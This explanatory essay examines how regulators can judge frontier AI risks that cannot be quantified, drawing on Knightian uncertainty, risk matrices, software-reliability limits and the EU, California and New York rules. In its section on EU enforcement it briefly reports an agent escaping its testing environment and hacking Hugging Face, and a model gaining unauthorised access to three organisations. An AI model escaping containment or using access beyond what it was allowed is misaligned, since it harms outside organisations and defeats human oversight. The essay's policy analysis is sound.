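# What regulators should accept from a developer when a risk cannot be quantified

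## Risk, uncertainty and the developer's burden of proof

In most countries, a regulator decides whether a new medicine or pesticide is safe enough to sell, relying largely on evidence that its developer supplies. The decision usually depends on risk, which is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. When likelihood and severity both come from data or a tested model, the regulator has a quantified risk, for example one serious liver injury for every 10,000 patients treated.

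Sometimes nobody can credibly estimate how likely a harm is. Regulators of drugs, chemicals, genetically modified crops and climate risk have faced this problem for decades, and each group has worked out what kinds of evidence it will accept instead of a number. The problem is now urgent for artificial intelligence too, because recent laws require developers of the most capable models to assess and limit the risk of catastrophes that have never happened.

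Those models are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. One harm is biological misuse. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, starts from the observation that few people who know how to make a biological weapon want to use one, and that a capable model could give the know-how to people who do. Another harm is cyber misuse. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages, so that ransomware attacks on small firms become more frequent and succeed more often. The third harm is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways its developer did not intend and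 may not be able to stop.

### Known odds, unknown odds, unknown outcomes

Much of the vocabulary comes from Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which tried to explain why businesses make profits at all. Knight observed that a business can treat some hazards as ordinary costs. Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the maker adds the loss to the price. Insurers can do the same with fire by pooling enough buildings. No one can say whether a particular house will burn, but an insurer can count how many similar houses burned in past years and charge accordingly. The odds of such hazards are known, either from counting, as with fires, or from pure calculation, as with a fair die.

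A manufacturer considering a large extension to the factory can easily name the possible results: the new capacity sells out, stands half idle, or ruins the firm. But the manufacturer has no set of sufficiently similar extensions to count in order to estimate how likely each result is. Knight proposed reserving the word "risk" for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for cases like this one, which are too unusual to group with others.

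Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the distinction between risk and uncertainty to regulation. He defines Knightian uncertainty as a state in which people can identify the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which a regulator might know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Bounds are sometimes enough to justify a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even if the benefits are at the low end. Sunstein thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty, with no usable bounds, is rare in regulation, though he also thinks that we now face some cases of it.

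It is worse not to have the right outcome on the list at all. The essay *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* imagines somebody 200 years ago trying to predict which science would be moving fastest in 2023. They could assign a probability to every science they knew and every future one they could imagine, and still would very likely never have thought of computer science.

Sunstein calls this condition ignorance. Carpenter and colleagues call it "radical uncertainty", a term they take from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King but use more narrowly. Kay (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, applies it to any uncertainty that neither better information nor a well-founded probability distribution can resolve, and his main example is an event that people did foresee. Before COVID-19, he and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist.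 But Kay thought it made no sense, before or after the event, to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

The term "deep uncertainty" covers both cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes and cases where they cannot list all the outcomes. The difference matters in practice because a regulator who knows the outcomes but not their probabilities can at least demand a safeguard against each one, while nobody can write a specific safeguard against an outcome that hasn't been identified.

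### Why the number may be out of reach

The most obvious reason a risk cannot be quantified is that there are no past cases to count. Ziosi and colleagues point to this lack of relevant historical data for loss of control. Developers can ask experts for their judgement instead, as other industries do for rare and severe accidents. However, Ziosi and colleagues consider the reliability of this method for frontier AI still underexplored.

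Historical data are less reliable for predicting attacks than for predicting hazards such as fires, because attackers study safeguards and adapt to them. A safeguard's success rate against last year's attackers may be a poor guide to its success against next year's. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams played malign groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model of that time made little appreciable difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have converged on something deadlier or found other ways to use the model, which a single exercise cannot show.

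Some products also change after testing. A tablet sold in a pharmacy is chemically the same as the one tested in the drug trial, but an AI model may gain abilities after its assessment, when users discover new ways of prompting it or somebody connects it to new tools. The testers may also have failed to draw out everything it could already do, and a determined user may get round its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that, under the EU's code of practice for such models, developers should allow for these possibilities with a safety margin, a gap between the assessed risk and the limit. It is hard to say how wide the margin should be when nobody knows how much the model will change.

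The last category is harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors may worry about liver damage from a new drug, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient. They still have to find out how often it occurs at a given dose. Medicine needed more than a century to reach that point, developing a shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems. Frontier AI has had far less time, and Carpenter and colleagues see the inability to list all the possible catastrophes as the central limit on current risk analysis.

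Familiar work has this problem as well as exotic technology. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams of staff at English teaching hospitals who had tried to list what could go wrong in prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics. They compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents from three years of the hospitals' own reports. Nine of the 22 were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The numbers are small, and hospital staff do not report everything, but these were experienced people who missed a common failure in their own daily work.

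### Why "high" times "moderate" is not arithmetic

When numbers are missing, assessors often use labels, such as "high" for severity and "moderate" for likelihood. These labels form an ordinal scale, which shows that high is more than moderate but not by how much. Deaths and euros are measured on a cardinal scale, where differences are meaningful and ten is twice five. Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths therefore gives an expected number of deaths. The product of two labels has no definite meaning, even if someone replaces the words with digits so that a spreadsheet can calculate it.

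Suppose a risk score multiplies severity by likelihood, with low counting as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. A hazard with high severity and low likelihood scores 3 × 1 = 3, while a hazard that is moderate on both scores 2 × 2 = 4 and so ranks as worse. If high counts as 5 instead, the labels stay in the same order, but the scores become 5 and 4 and the ranking reverses. Both sets of numbers fit the labels equally well.

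The hospital teams' method had this flaw built in. They scored each failure on ten-point scales for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. Shebl and colleagues show that a failure scored 3, 8 and 8 gets the same result, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity to each raises the first result by 64, to 256, and the second by 24, to 216, for reasons unrelated to patients.

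A risk matrix avoids explicit multiplication by placing the labels on a coloured grid, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that practitioners praise such grids as the tool of choice when they have little or no data, and credits the risk analyst Anthony Cox with showing that the results can be worse than random. Suppose a two-by-two grid splits probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at the halfway mark. A hazard at 0.45 on both falls in the lowest cell, although its risk (probability times severity) is about 0.20. A hazard with probability 0.55 and severity 0.10 falls in a higher cell, although its risk is only 0.055. Anyone who follows the grid will deal with the smaller risk first. Such mistakes can accumulate where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a fairly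 common pattern.

Labels are still useful for sorting, and a rule can attach a required control to each one, but they do not measure how much risk there is.

### Can't one always state a probability?

Many statisticians and economists would object to most of the above. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in, and people can have a degree of belief about anything, even an event with no history. The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave this view its best-known argument, the Dutch book. Someone who thinks rain and a dry day are each 60% likely tomorrow should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns €1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns €1 if it does not. They pay €1.20 and collect €1 whatever the weather. People can avoid such guaranteed losses only if their choices fit a consistent set of probabilities. Milton Friedman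 concluded that Knight's distinction was invalid, since we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on food risks in the EU, has built the Bayesian position into its working methods. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) hold that assessors can use subjective probability to quantify their uncertainty about any well-defined question, and should do so for as many sources of uncertainty as possible. They give good reasons. Verbal expressions of uncertainty are ambiguous and tend to carry value judgements that are not for scientists to make, and many decisions depend on comparing quantities.

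Kay argues that sensible people decline most bets. He neither knows nor cares which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, so he won't bet on it. That approach may work for a private citizen, but it is less helpful to a regulator, because licensing a product and refusing to license it are both gambles of a sort. Sunstein points out that waiting for better information can also lead to deaths.

A better reply is that one can always state a number, but it may not be useful for making a decision. The Dutch book argument only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, so one expert can put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20% without either being inconsistent. If the law allowed a licence when the estimated risk was below 1%, the outcome would depend on which expert the developer had hired. Sunstein borrows Jon Elster's example of asking a political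 scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could certainly be persuaded to give a number, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it.

A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. In an example adapted from Knight, one person knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, while another has counted them and found equal numbers. Both may put the chance of drawing red at 50%, and both may be right to act on that figure if they have to bet. A regulator who hears only "50%" cannot tell whether anyone has counted the balls, and for licensing that is most of what matters.

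Benford and colleagues concede much of this. Their claim covers well-defined questions, and they accept that assessors cannot include unknown unknowns. When assessors leave a source of uncertainty unquantified, their figure is conditional on what they assumed about it. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* therefore asks them to describe in words where each unquantified source arises in the assessment and why, how it affects the result, why they could not quantify it, what they assumed about it, and what could reduce it. EFSA asks for this even though it has gone further towards quantification than any other institution.

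### Estimates, showings and proof

Knight observed that a business owner estimates how things will turn out and also judges how far to trust that estimate. Owners can act on both judgements because the money is their own and they know their own minds. A regulator can't directly know how far a developer trusts its own estimates. Benford and colleagues describe uncertainty as personal and temporal, meaning that it belongs to particular assessors at a particular time.

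A showing is the evidence and reasoning that a developer gives a regulator to prove that a legal requirement is met. An estimate alone is not a showing. Suppose a developer's head of safety estimates a 0.1% chance that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon. A showing might not include a probability, but it would set out which tests the company ran, who ran them and how hard they tried, how the results lead to the conclusion, and what result would have overturned it.

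A developer's good track record can help regulators judge a risk that cannot be quantified. Knight observed that people constantly judge others by how their past predictions turned out. This treats one forecaster's predictions as a group of cases, even if the events predicted have little else in common. But regulators would have to judge predictions about catastrophes from a record on frequent, modest events, because nobody has a record on catastrophes.

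What a developer must show depends on two legal rules that are easily confused. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In many legal systems, a civil claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must remove reasonable doubt. Both rules are separate from the limit on risk, since a law could set a very strict limit but accept fairly weak evidence that a product meets it, or the reverse. Scientists should not make these choices alone. Under EFSA's division of labour, assessors describe the uncertainty and decision-makers decide what to do about it.

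If tests of a model's safeguards give equally good reasons to think that attackers could and could not get round them, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. On the same evidence, the model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it safe, but goes on sale if the regulator has to prove it dangerous before acting. Some versions of the precautionary principle are rules about who should bear this burden. Evenly balanced evidence is common under deep uncertainty, and the burden matters even more when the standard of proof is demanding. If the standard is near-certainty, almost every product gets through when the regulator bears the burden, and almost none does when the developer bears it.

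## What frontier AI laws ask developers to show

The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed duties on frontier developers so far. These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

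Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum level of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a developer has to address probability even when no credible estimate of it exists. The article gives no method for doing so.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places the initial burden of proving compliance on the developer, but it does not say how convincing the proof has to be. Developers may rely on a code of practice until European standards bodies publish a formal standard. Those who follow neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

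### The Code of Practice, step by step

Most large developers have chosen the code. Independent experts prepared it, the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and signing is voluntary (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. That chapter names Samwald, Bengio and Schaake as chairs (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Marta Ziosi, whose work on open problems in AI risk management appeared above, was a vice-chair. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although, according to the chapter, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

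The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its own model might pose.

Measure 2.2 is one sentence long. It requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and lets the company judge how many to write and in how much detail. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as one in which a systemic risk might materialise. On that wording alone, "a terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon" might meet the requirement.

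That sentence would not satisfy Measure 3.3, on risk modelling. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and the company has to build it on the scenarios. The company therefore has to set out the terrorist's route, from acquiring knowledge and obtaining materials to producing the weapon and releasing it. It can reason through each stage without assigning a probability, asking what the model adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere and which safeguard would interrupt the attempt. A regulator who doubts the conclusion can then say which stage they doubt.

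The company must also test the model. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, as well as open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which can reveal some harms that nobody has listed.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but its demands are much weaker. Estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The text's examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. Only the last uses numbers. The first two use ordinal labels that the code does not define, so two companies could both report "moderate" for risks that differ a thousandfold.

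A regulator could object that Measure 3.4 also requires state-of-the-art estimation methods, which the glossary places beyond ordinary best practice, and that an unexplained "moderate" does not meet that standard. The company could reply that the measure itself gives "moderate" as an example. The reporting rules in Measure 7.3 also help the company, because they require a description of the systemic risks and a justification, "including" the estimates. On a reading generous to the company, the estimate is part of the justification and does not need its own.

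The code requires companies to give more explicit support for their forecasts than for their assessments of risk. Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

### Tiers, margins and reasons

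Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the company must use tiers, which resemble hazard bands because it must also describe the safeguards it would need at each one. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company mainly has to measure the model's capabilities, though it may also include risk estimates in a tier's definition.

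In a hypothetical case, the company could start a tier when the model correctly answers 80% of a set of difficult laboratory questions. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can check that score, but nobody can check a claim that the annual chance of an attack is 0.1%. Capability tiers are therefore a sensible response to deep uncertainty. Their weakness is that a test score does not measure harm, so the company still has to explain why a model that scores below 80% is acceptably safe. Measure 4.1 requires it to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable.

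This design also gives the estimate from Measure 3.4 little role in the decision. The company must take its risk analysis into account, but no rule sets how much weight to give it. The company could write "moderate" in the report but decide entirely by the test score, so a label of "low" would have led to the same decision.

The code also leaves the safety margin open, with no minimum size or set unit. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for later gains in ability, incomplete testing and failing safeguards. In the invented case, the company might decide to add safeguards once the model scores 60%, which is 20 points below the tier. To defend a margin of 20 points rather than 5, it could show how far its earlier models' scores rose after release. Under the code, the margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a company that had underestimated its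 last three models would struggle to defend a narrow margin.

Measure 7.2 requires the most reasoning. In a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and include its safety margins. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

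By listing these conditions, the company says in advance what would undermine its own argument, and Measure 7.6 obliges it to update its report if one of them occurs. But the code also permits conditions too vague to be useful, such as "a significant increase in capabilities". A condition like "An outside team gets past our biology filter in under 40 hours" would be far better, because people outside the company could tell when it had been met.

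The drafters evidently thought the reasons more urgent than the rest of the report. A company acting in good faith may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report without delay containing everything Measure 7.2 requires. The full report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. It must also justify any decision not to use independent outside evaluators. Officials can use this material to check some of the evidence themselves, even when the risk estimate is a single word.

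The code lets companies skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but only in a recital, which guides interpretation and creates no separate duty.

### What the Commission can do about a weak showing

A developer has to deliver its report by the time the model goes on the market, and it does not have to wait for approval. Although the developer formally bears the burden of proof, if the evidence for the model's safety is evenly balanced, the model stays on sale until the Commission acts.

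The Commission has had the power to act since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating steps the AI Office can take: demand documents, evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and require changes. Under a Commission regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can obtain the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it for an evaluation. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

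These powers make a weak showing riskier for the company than the wording of Measure 3.4 suggests, because officials who doubt a label can test the model themselves. But the Commission bears part of the burden of proof when it wants to force a change. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it require safeguards against a systemic risk where its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The same article has a simpler power to make developers comply with their obligations, but that clause mentions only Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, and not Article 55. A separate clause lets the Commission restrict or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases, the July regulation also allows it to keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

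Whether the Commission can use all this depends partly on staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the supervisory team grow to at least 160 by 2030.

Enforcement so far has gone no further than requests for information. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office reportedly judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the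 first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Officials can check all of these, and she did not list a company's estimate of its own risk among the topics.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before putting them on the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, developers would not have to show the Commission anything for the testing period.

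### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers risks from a company's internal use of its models. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from internal use. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

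The statute defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. It is much less precise about likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Developers do not have to estimate the probability, even with a label such as "low" or "high".

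California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules give the framework some force, but they also reward vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" than a promise to stop at a score of 60%.

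New York nearly took a different approach. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it, dropping the prohibition and bringing the law close to California's. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts would have decided what it meant, and they could have ruled against a developer that had fully followed its own framework.

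### Who sets the acceptance criterion?

All three laws specify the kinds of harm that count, but they leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable and require them to state that limit. The laws differ mainly in what regulators can do about a poorly chosen limit. In the EU, the AI Office can reject a company's justification as inadequate, evaluate the model and demand more from the company. California can enforce the limit a company has chosen, but SB 53 gives it no clear way to object to the limit itself.

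The EU code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but it sets a specific minimum for security. There are decent reasons for leaving the first choice to developers. They know their models best, and a threshold written into a statute could be obsolete within a year. The code itself says that the most effective methods for making these models safe are still evolving. For security, however, a company must protect its models against, among others, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Engineers can design against that minimum, and it contains no probability. The code could have described a biological attacker in similar terms and required developers to show that the model would not help such a person much.

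Some members of the US Congress want to give the government a larger role. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act was close to the Californian model. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

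*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the heaviest burden of proof on developers by requiring them to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

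However, an approval rule does not by itself set the standard for approval. An official could refuse an application with the risk marked "moderate", but would still need to know what a good enough application looks like.

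## When a risk figure informs a decision and when it is a ritual

A regulator dissatisfied with ratings like "moderate" may ask for a percentage instead, but the percentage may be no better. A ritual number is one that someone produces because a form requires it, that no likely observation would change, and that no decision depends on. Suppose a developer has to report the annual probability that its model contributes to a biological attack, and it enters 0.1% on the form. Four tests help a regulator judge whether that figure is useful.

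One sign that a risk figure informs a decision is that someone can trace it to data or a tested model. An insurer can trace a fire rate to a count of burned houses. The developer might trace its 0.1% to a panel of named experts, which is weaker support, but the regulator can read their reasoning. If a manager chose 0.1% because 1% looked alarming and 0.01% looked complacent, the regulator has no data or reasoning about the risk to examine.

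The regulator can also ask what evidence would change the figure. Suppose an outside team gets past the model's biology filter in an afternoon. If the developer had said beforehand how much such a result would raise the estimate, it was using the figure to record what it knew. If it would still put 0.1% on the form, its estimate does not depend on the testing.

The method's record also matters. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check catastrophe estimates this way, including those from numerical models of AI harm, but developers can at least test the same method on smaller, more frequent events.

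The last test is whether any decision depends on the figure. The regulator can look for the value at which the decision would change. If the regulator must by law refuse a licence when the risk is above 1%, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten or more could change the outcome. Under the EU code, a company that decides by capability tier could replace 0.1% with 5% and still release the model.

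A figure can fail some of these tests and pass others. An untraceable estimate is not a ritual if it decides a licence application, but it can then do more damage than a figure that everybody ignores.

### Three divided by n

Aircraft software is the clearest case of a figure that no test can support, because of simple arithmetic. Suppose engineers run a program *n* times and it never fails. The failure rate is probably still above zero. If the program fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, the left side is close to −*np*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

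After 300 runs without a failure, engineers can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but they can't rule out lower rates. This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If 1,000 random attempts to get past an AI model's safeguards all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts. That bound does not hold against attackers who choose their attempts carefully.

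The same rule applies to hours of operation. Civil aviation authorities want failures that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers would cut that to 340 years, but strictly speaking the engineers would have to start again each time they changed the program.

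In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways to quantify the reliability of software with a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, just waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

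Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

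Redundancy looked more promising. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Without independence, the hourly failure probability in the three-version example could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

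At these rates, testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently. In another example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Their figure would have a derivation and several decimal places, but nobody would have tested the assumption behind it at such low failure rates.

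The argument is weaker for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's testing time falls to 1.3 years. Engineers can't speed up testing this way for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considers whether a Bayesian could do better by starting from a degree of belief. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates and then sees *t* hours without a failure. The chance that the software survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. The assessor still needs about a billion failure-free hours to put the risk of failure in the next hour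 at one in a billion. An assessor can reach that figure sooner only by starting out nearly convinced that the software is that reliable, and then most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

### Grading the work instead

Butler and Finelli thought that engineers had to relax the requirement or give up on proving it by experiment, and they liked neither option. Aviation authorities had already settled on a way to manage the problem. DO-178B, an industry guideline from December 1992 that American and European authorities accepted, grades software by the worst its failure could cause, from level A for software that could cause a crash to level E for software with no effect on safety.

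The level determines how rigorously the developer must work. The current version, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the result by itself, and someone other than the programmer must do the checking for many objectives. The guideline states that reaching a level does not imply a failure rate. Safety engineers still calculate failure rates for hardware, but they cannot enter "level A" into the calculation as a failure rate of one in a billion.

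An inspector can check whether the developer met these objectives, which is a large improvement on a figure that would take 340,000 years to confirm. But nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The scheme also depends on judging severity correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS could push the nose down when one sensor was faulty. US accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Two crashes killed 346 people, although the software had done what its specification required.

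Other industries kept numerical targets for failure rates. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's approach as quantifying risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. For functions that run continuously, its strictest level corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between one in a billion and one in 100 million hours. Demonstrating even the higher rate by testing takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure. Ladkin (2005) had already considered claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate, and advised that it is "best simply to give them up."

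### Labels can be just as empty

A regulator can't avoid these problems by using a risk matrix. Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* shows that such a grid can guarantee little. Cox starts by requiring only that every hazard in a red cell carry more risk than every hazard in a green one.

Even this requirement rules out many of the grids in use. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because some hazards just on the green side of the edge carry more risk than others just on the red side. No cell in the column for the lowest probabilities can be red either, because that column runs down to zero and so includes hazards with almost no risk, however severe they would be. Yet people want to colour rare catastrophes red, and most of the discussion of frontier AI risk is about them. They may well be right, but the rating then reflects a policy of treating catastrophes as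 special, which the regulator should defend openly.

Cox also found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs receive the same rating, and risks in the same red cell may differ enormously.

The two-by-two grid described earlier misranked one pair of hazards, but it can do far worse. Suppose probability and severity always add up to 0.75, so that likelier hazards are milder. A hazard below 0.5 on both counts as "low", and its risk is at least 0.125. A hazard above 0.5 on either counts as "medium", and its risk is always less than 0.125. Every "medium" hazard is therefore a smaller risk than every "low" one, so the grid ranks all of those pairs wrongly, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right.

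### Why institutions want the figure anyway

Butler and Finelli noticed that once ultrareliability became a requirement, people had a great incentive to build models that could produce an ultrareliable estimate. The historian Theodore Porter gives a more general explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Officials have little need for figures when others trust their judgement, but turn to them when outsiders suspect favouritism or incompetence. Porter wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." When a parliamentary committee looked into life insurance in 1853, British actuaries were secure enough to resist fixed rules and insist on their own discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position, because a 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed the costs, and railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked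 its calculations. The Corps responded by making its methods ever more elaborate and uniform.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors often cannot observe what matters, such as whether teaching is good, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce whatever auditors can inspect. A regulator of AI could fall into the same habit as these auditors by confirming that a developer followed a documented procedure to reach a risk figure of 0.1%, without asking whether the procedure can estimate the risk.

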